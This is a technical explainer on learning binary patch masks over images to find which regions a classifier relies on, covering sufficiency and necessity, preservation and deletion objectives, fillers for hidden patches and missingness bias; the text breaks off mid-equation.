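# Learning Binary Masks over Image Patches: Finding Irrelevant and Spurious Regions, and Training through Discrete Choices

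## What a patch mask is and what it is meant to show

A binary patch mask assigns each square of a regular grid over an image a one to keep it or a zero to hide it. Researchers learn such masks to find out which parts of an image a classifier needs for its decision, and especially to catch classifiers that depend on the background.

An image classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its decision, and that probability is its confidence. Neither shows which part of the image the classifier relied on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could score 100% on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the bear.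 We could discover this by hiding the bear and leaving the snow, but not by measuring accuracy on similar pictures.

### Patches, tokens and masks

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, too many to switch on and off one at a time. It is easier to switch square patches, which one common type of network, the vision transformer, already uses. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this network, which cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. With P = 16, the photograph becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies these values by a learned matrix and adds a code for the patch's position. The resulting vector is called a token, a term borrowed from language models, where it means a word or a piece of one. The network processes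 an extra "class token" alongside the 196, and a small final layer turns the class token's last state into class probabilities.

A token represents only its own patch when it enters the network, but in later layers it takes in information from all the other tokens. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that hiding background patches in the input barely affected accuracy, yet the deep features at those positions correlated strongly with the class token. A patch mask in the plain sense therefore acts on the input.

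For 196 patches there are 2¹⁹⁶ possible masks, about 10⁵⁹, which is too many to try. A coarser grid reduces the number of masks but loses detail, since one large square may contain both a beak and the reeds behind it. A soft mask allows any value between 0 and 1, so a patch can be faded instead of removed. In the notation of *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), an image x and a mask m give a masked-in image x ⊙ m and a masked-out image x ⊙ (1 − m), where ⊙ multiplies position by position.

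### Core and spurious regions

The core region of a picture is the part that the label names, such as the bird in a bird photograph. A spurious region predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label names. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) separates the two by the definition of the object. A dog's limbs are core because they are part of a dog, while food, vases or flowers that often appear beside an object are spurious. This distinction is a human judgement about meaning. A mask can locate the evidence a classifier uses, but deciding whether that evidence is spurious requires a person or an outline that a person has drawn.

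The usual benchmark is Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The rest appear on the opposite background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

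Label and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. A classifier that ignores the bird and reports the background would be right 95% of the time on images mixed as in training, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 reached 97.3% accuracy on average (weighted to the training proportions) and 60.0% on the worst group. Its training accuracy was 100% even on the worst group, so the problem could not be seen from training accuracy. A harsher version of the dataset removes the exceptions, so that every training bird matches its background. In the experiments of *AIM*, a paper on classifiers with built-in masks, an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny network scored 81.6% on the worst group after training on the 95% version and 39.6% after training on the harsher one.

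Worst-group accuracy requires test images with group labels and summarizes performance over a whole dataset. A patch mask marks a region of a single image, though what that region means has to be stated carefully.

### Sufficient, necessary, irrelevant

Suppose a mask keeps 20 of 196 patches and the classifier still outputs "waterbird". This shows that the 20 patches are enough for the decision, but not that the classifier needs them or that the other 176 do not matter.

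The kept patches are *sufficient* if hiding all the others leaves the decision unchanged. They are *necessary* if hiding only them changes the decision. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines both terms this way, but also requires the smallest such set. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition from logic, under which a feature is *irrelevant* if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Here, a set is sufficient only if it determines the decision whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

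Three toy classifiers show how some of the claims can be true while others are false. The photograph contains a head, a tail and some sky, and the mask keeps only the head.

| Rule of the classifier | What is true | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" if the head or the tail is in view | The head is sufficient | The head is necessary; the tail is irrelevant |
| "Bird" only if both are in view | The head is necessary | The head is sufficient; the tail is irrelevant |
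| "Bird" for every image, even a blank one | The tail and sky are irrelevant, and the head is sufficient | The head is necessary |

If the hidden patches are irrelevant in Huang and colleagues' sense, the kept patches must be sufficient. Mask learning usually starts with sufficiency, however, and the patches hidden by a sufficient mask are not necessarily irrelevant. In one of their examples, a classifier takes four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. A mask that keeps {1, 2} hides both 3 and 4, although feature 3 could have replaced either kept feature and feature 4 never affects the output. No single feature is necessary, but hiding any two of the first three changes the output.

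Photographs contain this kind of redundancy too. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided images into 7 by 7 patches and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for 80% of the images in the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of 50,000 photographs. Some images had several sufficient sets with no patch in common, and the network could recognise one goldfinch from any of three regions. A method that returns one mask per image would show only one of those regions, and the viewer would assume that the rest of the image didn't matter to the network.

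With real classifiers, unlike the toy ones, a set of pixels that is sufficient when the rest of the image is hidden may no longer be sufficient when more of the image is shown. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a ResNet50 to output "ladybug" with everything else blacked out. Restoring 20 or fewer of the missing pixels changed the output to "eft", a young newt, although the model output "ladybug" for the whole photograph. Sufficiency under one particular way of hiding pixels is therefore weaker than logical sufficiency.

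How much of the image is needed also depends on what has to stay the same. In Kelly and Chockler's tests, the pixels sufficient for the top label averaged about 4% of the image, but some of these sets kept the label with very little confidence. For a washbasin, confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04. When they required a set to be sufficient, necessary and match the original confidence, it covered about 53% of the image.

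A mask is therefore better evidence that a classifier can rely on a spurious region than that it doesn't. If a mask keeps only the water and the classifier still outputs "waterbird", then the water is enough for that prediction, at least when the bird is hidden in that way. If the mask keeps only the bird and the output is still "waterbird", the water may still be a second sufficient set, so ruling out reliance on the background takes further tests. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that a sufficient set isn't necessary when the part left out also contains important features.

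### Explaining a classifier, or building one

People put masks to two uses that are easy to confuse because the pictures look the same.

In one, the classifier is already trained and its weights stay frozen, because the aim is to learn what it relies on. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, fit a separate soft mask to each image over 2,000 steps, adjusting the mask and a limit on its size until the kept pixels preserve a chosen output of the network. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network, on 250,000 images, to produce masks for the frozen classifier. Once trained, this network masks a new image in a single pass and can handle more than a hundred images a second.

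In the other use, the mask is part of the classifier. One network, the selector, takes the full image and outputs the mask, and a second, the predictor, classifies the image from the kept patches. To make the classifier more robust, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, train the two networks jointly so that the predictor cannot use background that the selector has removed. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) aims to explain predictions. It trains networks to output a small sufficient subset of the input along with each prediction, and reports predictive performance comparable to that of ordinary training.

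What a mask is evidence of depends on whether it was fitted to an existing classifier or built into a new one. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes its built-in masks as faithful to the masked prediction "by nature", since that prediction comes from the masked image. Whether they also account for the prediction on the unmasked image is an empirical question, which the paper tests separately by adding and removing pixels in order of importance and tracking the output. Someone auditing a classifier already in use needs a mask fitted to that classifier, because masks from a new model with a built-in selector are not evidence about the old one, even if the new model classifies better.

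### Why hard masks, and what learning them requires

Soft masks are easier to learn, but hard ones are preferred because a faded patch still carries information. If two neighbouring pixels of brightness 200 and 100 are dimmed to a tenth, they become 20 and 10, and a network can still amplify the edge between them. In *Spatiotemporal Data Fusion for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2018), networks that had to restore a masked area in photographs of faces did better when the mask was half-transparent than when it was binary, and the paper attributes most of the gain to what remained visible under the mask. Masks on a transformer's attention have the same problem. According to Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, regions with low mask values still contribute weak signals. The effect on accuracy varies. In the two-stage model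 of 2025, replacing hard masks with soft ones lowered worst-group accuracy modestly, from 88.6% to 86.3%, on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures with misleading backgrounds. The stronger argument for a hard mask is that if a patch's value is exactly zero and the masking acts on the input, a reader can conclude that the predictor did not use that patch's contents. Some soft masks come close to this, and those of Trędowicz and colleagues typically end up nearly binary.

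Learning the mask is the difficult part. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function summarizes the network's errors as a single number L, and the gradient gives, for each adjustable weight w, the rate ∂L/∂w at which L would change if w rose slightly. Training replaces each w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats this many thousands of times on fresh batches of images. Backpropagation computes all these rates at once. It starts at the loss and works back through the network, multiplying the derivatives of successive operations using the chain rule.

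A mask value that must be 0 or 1 cannot be adjusted in small steps, so many methods instead adjust a probability for each patch and draw the mask at random. The mask value for patch i is a Bernoulli variable: mᵢ is 1 with keep probability pᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Its average is pᵢ and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest at pᵢ = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, where the mask is no longer random. If all 196 patches have a keep probability of 0.25, a draw keeps 49 of them on average, each at full strength, and the selection changes from draw to draw. A soft mask with the value 0.25 everywhere would pass all 196 at quarter strength every time. The keep probabilities are continuous, so they are the kind of quantity gradient descent can adjust, but the loss depends on them through the random draw, which has no useful derivative.

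## Deciding what the mask should find

What a learned mask shows depends on the loss it was trained to reduce. The standard objective adds two costs: the classifier's loss on the masked image and a charge for every patch kept. For one image with N patches it is

J(p) = E[L(m)] + λ(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

Here m is a mask drawn with keep probabilities p₁ to p_N, L(m) is the loss when the classifier receives only the patches that m keeps, E is the average over draws, and λ is the size penalty. The sum of the keep probabilities is the average number of patches kept. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) minimised an objective of this kind separately for each image, starting every keep probability at 0.5. The hidden patches also need a replacement, which the next section covers.

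L is often −ln(probability) for one class. If the classifier mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, only a mask fitted to "waterbird" can show which patches were enough to produce the mistake. A mask fitted to "landbird" shows the evidence for the correct class. L can also measure how much the full set of class probabilities changes when patches are hidden. The mask then tends to keep every prominent object in the picture, because each one contributes to the probability of some class.

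### What λ means

Keeping a patch adds a penalty of λ. If all the other patches are held fixed, the patch is therefore worth keeping only if hiding it raises the loss by more than λ.

The same rule holds for random masks. If the patches are drawn independently, J is a straight-line function of each keep probability, with slope

∂J/∂pᵢ = λ − (E[L | mᵢ = 0] − E[L | mᵢ = 1]).

The bracket is the rise in expected loss from hiding patch i. When this rise is greater than λ, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises pᵢ. When it is less than λ, pᵢ falls. The objective is linear in each pᵢ, so it reaches its minimum at pᵢ = 0 or pᵢ = 1. Some mask of zeros and ones therefore does at least as well as any random mask for that image.

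With L = −ln(probability) and λ = 0.05, a patch stays if hiding it would cut the class's probability by more than about 5% of its value. The penalty for keeping all 196 patches is then 9.8, while a uniform guess among 1,000 classes has a loss of only ln(1000) ≈ 6.9. If a blank image produces such a guess, no mask that keeps more than 138 patches can have a lower sum of loss and penalty than the blank one. Splitting each patch into four also quadruples the penalty for the same area, so λ has to be chosen separately for each grid size.

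Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the classifier's response and the mask's area are not measured in the same unit, so masks made with different values of λ are hard to compare. The choice of such a constant can also determine whether training produces a useful mask at all. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, trained binary masks with a penalty on the information left in the masked image. When the penalty's constant was too small, the keep probabilities all moved towards 1, and when it was large enough, they fell to zero. One remedy was to adjust the constant during training to keep the penalised quantity within a chosen range.

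### Two patches that can replace each other

Suppose an image has only two patches, one showing the object and one showing the background. The table gives the classifier's probability for the true class under each of the four masks, and the total loss at two values of λ.

| Patches visible | Probability | Loss | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and background | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.151 | 0.071 |
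| Object only | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Background only | 0.93 | 0.073 | 0.123 | 0.083 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

At λ = 0.05 the optimal mask keeps only the background patch, and at λ = 0.01 it keeps both the object and background patches. The switch happens at λ = 0.021 because removing the object while keeping the background raises the loss by 0.021.

The classifier uses the object even though the mask for λ = 0.05 leaves it out. With the background hidden, the object raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90. The mask omits the object because it adds little once the background is visible. One small mask can therefore show that the background is enough, but not that the object was unused.

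The opposite mistake is also possible. At λ = 0.1, the background alone still has the lowest total, 0.173, compared with 0.205 for the object alone. But a training run that has settled on the object will stay there, because adding the background would raise the total to 0.251. The resulting mask would make the classifier appear to rely on the bird, although the water alone would have produced a higher probability.

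Searching for several masks reduces this risk. The object scores 95% and the background 98%, so both count as sufficient sets under the 90% threshold of Shitole and colleagues. Their beam search starts from several promising patches, adds one patch at a time to each set, and keeps only the best-scoring sets. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same kind of search to irregular image segments and collects as many minimal sufficient sets as it can for each image.

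Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran such a search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each cut into 49 patches. They found an average of 6.9 sufficient sets per image for VGG19, an older convolutional network, and 8.9 for the transformer Swin-T, though sets for the same image can share patches. When they removed patches from these sets, Swin-T had about 7,300 smaller subsets per image that still kept at least half of the original confidence, against 330 for VGG19. The same λ can therefore produce masks of different sizes on two classifiers of similar accuracy, and a smaller mask does not by itself mean that the decision depends on less of the image.

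### Preservation and deletion

The objective so far is a preservation objective, which selects the smallest set of patches that keeps the decision. A deletion objective selects the smallest set whose removal destroys it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described both as games. The deletion game minimizes the class score that remains after the removal, plus λ for each unit of area removed.

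In the two-patch example, suppose the deletion mask minimizes ln(probability) plus λ for each removed patch. At λ = 0.05, this objective is −0.051 with nothing removed, −0.055 with the background removed, −0.023 with the object removed, and −0.593 with both removed. The deletion mask therefore marks both patches, including the object, which the preservation mask left out. Removing either patch alone lowers the probability only a little, but removing both lowers it a lot, so each patch must be able to substitute for the other.

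In the toy classifiers of the previous section, the rule "head or tail" gives a smallest sufficient set of one patch and a smallest destroying set of two, while "head and tail" reverses the sizes. Kelly and Chockler prove a related result for monotonic classifiers, where showing more of the image never undoes a decision. In these classifiers, every sufficient set overlaps every destroying set. If two did not overlap, hiding the destroying set would leave the sufficient set visible, and the decision would survive. A deletion mask must therefore cover part of every alternative source of evidence. Image classifiers are not monotonic, as the ladybug image whose label changed to newt showed, so this is only a strong tendency in real networks.

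Photographs show both patterns. Dabkowski and Gal show a picture of seals in which a small region with part of one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, while destroying the prediction required removing a much larger region. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough for the classification but removing it did not lower the confidence. By contrast, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion generally gave sparser masks than preservation, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. This would be expected if the classifier needs several parts together, although a small change can also break a prediction for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

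Deletion can expose a misleading cue. On a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They checked this by blurring each in turn, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more. This check matters because it tested the region separately from the optimisation that had found it. Some of the training images for that class did appear to contain more spoons than jars.

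A deletion objective is also easier to satisfy by accident. Chang and colleagues saw more meaningless specks in their deletion masks. They suggested that this happens because a mask can lower the score for one ImageNet class by raising the probability of any of the other 999, whereas to preserve the score it must leave evidence for that particular class. They used preservation for the rest of their experiments. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) points out that an output "far" from the original has no obvious definition. Its deletion objective instead moves the prediction towards the output for an uninformative input. On synthetic data, this version recovered more of the relevant inputs than preservation did, but it was worse on every other measure.

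The search can also stall. In the two-patch example at λ = 0.1, removing either patch alone from the full image does not lower the score enough to outweigh the penalty, although removing both does. Gradient descent starting from the full image would therefore stop with nothing removed. Fong and Vedaldi started from a circular mask in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the score by 99%, which avoids this problem.

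Some methods combine the two aims. Fong and colleagues describe a hybrid that maximises the score of the kept part minus the score of the rest. In the example, using probabilities, this difference is 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03 for the background alone and 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 for both patches. At λ = 0.05 the hybrid would keep both, whereas preservation kept only the background. The hybrid is the better default for an audit of spurious reliance, but the audit should also report the separate scores, because a mask that marks both patches does not show whether the classifier requires both or could use either one alone.

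### Smoothness, and limits in place of λ

A mask that can change at every pixel can alter the network's decision by adding patterns to the image instead of hiding evidence. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks added swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised the cup. To prevent this, they optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, shifted it slightly at random during training, and added a total-variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values.

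On a binary patch grid with squared differences, total variation counts the neighbouring pairs with one patch kept and the other hidden. A single kept patch away from the edge has four such pairs. Four kept patches have eight if they form a square block and sixteen if they are scattered. The penalty therefore favours compact regions, which look tidier but may be wrong. If a classifier uses a bird's beak and a strip of water at the far side of the picture, a strong smoothness term heavily penalises a mask that shows both. Large patches already rule out fine patterns, so they need less smoothing than pixels do.

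Because λ is hard to choose, some researchers fix one of the two quantities and optimise the other. Fong and colleagues fixed the area. For each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, they looked for the mask with the highest class score, then took the smallest area at which the score matched that of the full image. To keep the area fixed, they sorted the mask's values and penalised their distance from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. The method also produces a curve of score against area, which shows how much the choice of size matters.

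The alternative is to fix a limit on the loss. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, introduced this approach, called DiffMask, for language models. The aim is to keep as few inputs as possible while the divergence D between the original and masked outputs stays below a margin. Training minimises

(number kept) + μ(D − margin),

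and adjusts the multiplier μ as it goes. If D is above the margin, μ rises and accuracy counts for more, and if D is below it, μ falls and the mask can shrink. Dividing through by μ gives back the standard objective with λ = 1/μ, so in effect training searches for the λ that meets the limit.

A limit on the increase in loss is easier to specify than λ, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In the two-patch example, the mask needs both patches if the limit is 0.02. At 0.03, the background alone is enough, but the object alone is not. At 0.06, either patch is enough, and both score equally under the objective. Each answer is correct for its limit, but none of them describes how the classifier uses the object.

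### One mask per image, or a selector for all

All these objectives can be minimised separately for each image, or averaged over many images to train a selector. The two approaches differ in speed and can give different masks.

Dabkowski and Gal argued in 2017 that masks fitted to single images overfit. Hundreds of steps on one picture leave plenty of room for artifacts, and the strong smoothing needed to suppress them blurs the mask. Their selector, an early alternative, produced soft masks, and its training combined four terms:

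λ₁ × total variation + λ₂ × average mask value − ln f(kept) + λ₃ × f(removed)^λ₄,

where f(kept) and f(removed) are the probabilities of the chosen class when the classifier sees only the kept or only the removed part. The last term is a deletion objective. The exponent λ₄ was 0.3, so the penalty stays noticeable even for small probabilities: it is 0.25 at a probability of 0.01 and still 0.13 at 0.001, before the weight λ₃ = 5. The selector received the class as an input, but at first it learned to ignore this and always marked the most prominent object. They corrected this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and applying only the size penalty in those cases.

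The masks were tested by comparing the tightest box around each one with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, 36.7% of the masks' boxes were wrong, against 34.3% for a network trained on human-drawn boxes. That is a good result for finding objects, but it is little evidence of how well the masks find spurious cues. If a classifier recognised polar bears by the snow, a mask that correctly marked the snow would count as an error.

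De Cao and colleagues had a deeper objection to fitting one mask at a time. Part of an input may turn out to be removable even though the model used it, a problem they call hindsight bias. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and it was right over 99% of the time. To be that accurate, it must have counted both digits. Yet an exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient input always kept a single digit, because one 8 alone also contains more 8s than 1s. Their selector read the network's internal states and had to use one rule for all sequences, so it could not pick a convenient digit for each. Once those states contained the question, the selector kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) raises the same concern for graph networks, and also trains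 its masks on many examples before using them on new ones.

The single 8 is still a correct answer because it is sufficient, but it should not be read as a record of what the network used. For spurious regions, a mask fitted to one image can prove that a patch of water is enough for that image, while a selector is better suited to showing what the classifier relies on across a class. But a selector is itself a network and can make errors, so each of its masks needs to be checked by running the classifier on the masked image. If the selector is trained together with the classifier, it can also encode the label in its choice of patches, a failure discussed in a later section.

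*Vision DiffMask* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapted DiffMask to vision transformers. Its selector consists of 14 small networks called gates. One gate reads the patch tokens before the transformer adds position codes, another reads them afterward, and the other twelve each read the output of one layer. Each gate outputs a value for every patch, and the selector multiplies these values, so a single zero hides the patch. Training limited the divergence between the original and masked predictions to 0.1. When the original prediction is confident, that limit corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 or more for the same class after masking.

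Vision DiffMask was first tested on a task with a known answer. A transformer learned to count the red squares in a 3 by 3 grid, with the other squares in six different colours, and reached 100% accuracy. The red squares alone are enough to work out the count, and so are all the others, so a good mask should show exactly one of these sets. In the paper's examples, Vision DiffMask did so every time, while three established methods sometimes failed. The task has the same redundancy as the two-patch example, since the two correct masks have no square in common.

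On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Nalmpantis and colleagues removed patches in order of their scores and tracked the classifier's accuracy. When they removed the least important patches first, accuracy held up better with Vision DiffMask than with any of the three rival methods (an area under the curve of 21.8, against 17.8 for the next best). Removing the most important patches first should make accuracy fall quickly, and on this test Vision DiffMask came third of the four. The researchers attribute this to their masks having hard boundaries and barely ranking the patches inside them. This fits the objective, which is about finding patches that can be hidden, not ranking the ones that are kept.

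The method sometimes left out plain parts of the main object, such as a horse, while keeping a secondary object, such as its rider. This could be a selector error, or the classifier may use riders to recognise horses. Only a separate test with the rider hidden could show which. Training also worked from some random starts and failed from others with the same settings. If the first masks hid too much, μ could fall to zero, leaving only the size penalty, which is lowest when the whole image is hidden.

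### Ranking patches instead of choosing a size

Every approach so far requires someone to choose a λ, an area or a limit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid this by training for all sizes at once. Each patch i has a score sᵢ. At every step the method draws a random budget k and gives the patch the mask value

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c_k),

where σ is the sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and c_k is the shift that makes the values add up to k. A larger budget means a larger shift, so every patch's value rises with k and the order of the patches never changes. The masks therefore fit inside one another like Russian dolls. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over random budgets. There is no size penalty, and afterwards the user can keep the top k patches for any k.

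The masks are soft during training, which avoids the missing derivative, but the hard masks used at the end must be tested separately. The fixed order is also a restriction. In the two-patch example, a good ranking puts the background first and the object second, but it cannot show that the object alone would nearly have been enough. If the best single patch is not in the best pair, no ranking can give the best mask at both sizes.

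Most of the paper concerns language models, and its vision test uses a single image of a dog and a cat. The classifier is a vision transformer with 196 patch tokens. The target was the classifier's raw score for "basenji", a breed of dog, minus its score for "Siamese cat". Training took 2,000 steps, or about 30 seconds. The dog's face and paws ranked highest and the cat's face and ears lowest, and the top 2% of patches, about four, were enough to make "basenji" the most probable class. The ranking also scored higher than those of the other methods on a curve of how well the top patches alone maintain the target, but the method had been trained on the same image to optimise something close to this measure. Arora and colleagues conclude only that the algorithm transfers to vision transformers. The paper does not test whether its rankings reveal spurious regions across a dataset.

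## Deciding what replaces a hidden patch

Every objective in the previous section depends on what the classifier outputs when some patches are hidden, but a photograph cannot simply lack a patch. A convolutional network slides small filters over a full rectangle of pixels, and every pixel needs a value. If x̂ is a replacement image, the classifier receives

m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂,

and a mask that is sufficient with one x̂ may not be sufficient with another.

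Chang and colleagues start from a definition that does not depend on any one filler. They treat the hidden region as unobserved, so the output should be an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

p(class | visible) = E[p(class | visible, hidden)],

where the hidden part is drawn from natural images that fit the visible part. If only a bird's head is in view, this means averaging over all plausible bodies and backgrounds. Nobody can compute that average exactly. The practical methods either approximate it or change the network so that it needs no filler.

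### Colours, blur and generated content

The simplest filler is a constant colour. Black is popular because inputs near zero seem neutral, but *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that this choice is arbitrary when only part of the image is black or when the network adds its own constants. The average colour of the training images, a grey, is also common. Random noise has no fixed colour but adds texture. All three fillers completely erase the patch's contents.

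A constant colour can also resemble the object. Nouwens (2026) tested this in *Masking your problems away*, a bachelor thesis from Delft, by pasting black handwritten digits onto small photographs. Each digit had its own set of training backgrounds, so the background predicted the digit. A small selector, trained together with the classifier, produced a soft mask over the pixels. When the mask could only darken pixels, accuracy on new backgrounds was no better than without a mask. Darkening the surroundings of a black digit makes it harder to see, so the mask values stayed close to 1, which left the image unchanged. When the mask could only lighten pixels, accuracy improved once each digit had more than about eight training backgrounds. The pattern reversed with white digits. Fading towards mid-grey helped with both black and white digits, though not clearly with magenta ones. The network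 was tiny and the masks were soft, so the effect may differ in size for hard patch masks on photographs. The same problem should still occur there, because a crow surrounded by black patches loses its outline.

Blurring a hidden patch keeps it closer to a natural image. *Simplified Concrete Dropout*, by Korsch, Shadaydeh and Denzler, uses blur to explain bird classifiers because it removes fine detail while keeping the image close to the classifier's training data, and because it needs no additional model. However, Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the label of some images after blurring them entirely. Blur is therefore a poor choice for testing whether a classifier relies on the background, because it preserves colours such as the blue of a lake.

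Chang and colleagues approximated the average with a generative model, in a method they call FIDO, for "fill-in the dropout". At each training step FIDO draws a batch of binary masks, and a network trained to complete photographs fills in the hidden pixels. They compared this filler with five others: the mean colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby visible pixels, and a simpler generative model. To score a mask, they cropped the image to the tightest box around it, enlarged the crop, and computed

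ln(share of the image in the box) − ln(probability of the class on the crop),

with the share set to at least 0.05. A low score means that a small crop is still recognisable. Over 50,000 images the best generator scored −0.02, against 0.77 for blur and 0.84 for the mean colour. It also had the worst agreement of the six with boxes that people had drawn around the objects (57.0% wrong, against 46.7% for nearby pixels). For masks meant to find spurious cues, that is no defect in itself.

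A more serious problem with generated content is that it can restore what the mask hid. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that if a mask hides a dog's snout, the generator may paint the snout back in. Similarly, if the mask keeps only a duck, a good generator will probably surround it with water, restoring the spurious cue that the mask was supposed to remove. This result is correct under the averaging definition, because ducks usually do appear on water. But an uninformative filler is better than a realistic one for an audit, which is meant to test what happens when that association doesn't hold.

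A generator also requires a hard mask, which marks exactly which pixels to replace. Chang and colleagues combined their generator with soft masks, so they had to choose a threshold to convert each one. On 1,000 images, the share of wrong boxes ranged from 57.5% to 90.2% depending on the threshold.

### Missingness bias

A classifier processes a black square like any other part of the picture, rather than as missing information, and this can change its prediction. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias.

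They measured it on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs by removing 16 by 16 patches one after another, either at random or in order of estimated importance. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million weights, and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. With half the patches removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions were already largely unrelated to the photograph when a quarter of the image, about 49 patches, was missing. ViT-S's prediction usually stayed the same or moved to a related class. For one picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

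Scattered black squares look like a crossword, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found further evidence that the pattern itself lowers accuracy. They blacked out more and more patches of a ResNet-50's input images and averaged its accuracy over all amounts of masking. The average was 34.0% when they removed the most important patches first and 18.1% when they removed patches at random. Losing the important patches should lower accuracy more, but those patches tend to lie together, so the masked image looks less like a maze.

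Changing the colour doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues got similar results with the mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blur and very large patches each reduced the bias, but neither removed it.

In mask learning, the loss is measured on masked images, so it partly reflects the filler. Jain and colleagues fitted masks on a 14 by 14 grid for ResNet-50, using the deletion method of Fong and Vedaldi with black as the filler. When they then blacked out the patches that each mask marked as most important, the predictions changed no faster than with random patches. Because this test also used black patches, it cannot show whether the masks were wrong or the filler hid the difference. Either way, the masks provided no usable evidence about the classifier.

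In an audit, the bias can make patches appear necessary or sufficient when they are not. If hiding the lake changes the prediction from "waterbird" to "crossword puzzle", the lake will appear necessary even if the classifier never used it. If the filler happens to push the prediction toward "waterbird", an almost empty image will appear sufficient.

### Removing tokens from a transformer

Vision transformers allow a more direct form of hiding because they can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the hidden patches' tokens after adding the position codes, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions.

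The alternative is to keep all the tokens and block attention to the hidden ones. Attention is the operation by which tokens exchange information. Each token i has three vectors, a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. The match between the query of token i and the key of token j determines how much of token j's value goes into the new state of token i. Aniraj and colleagues, in the two-stage model of 2025, add a mask matrix M to these matches:

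Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M)V,

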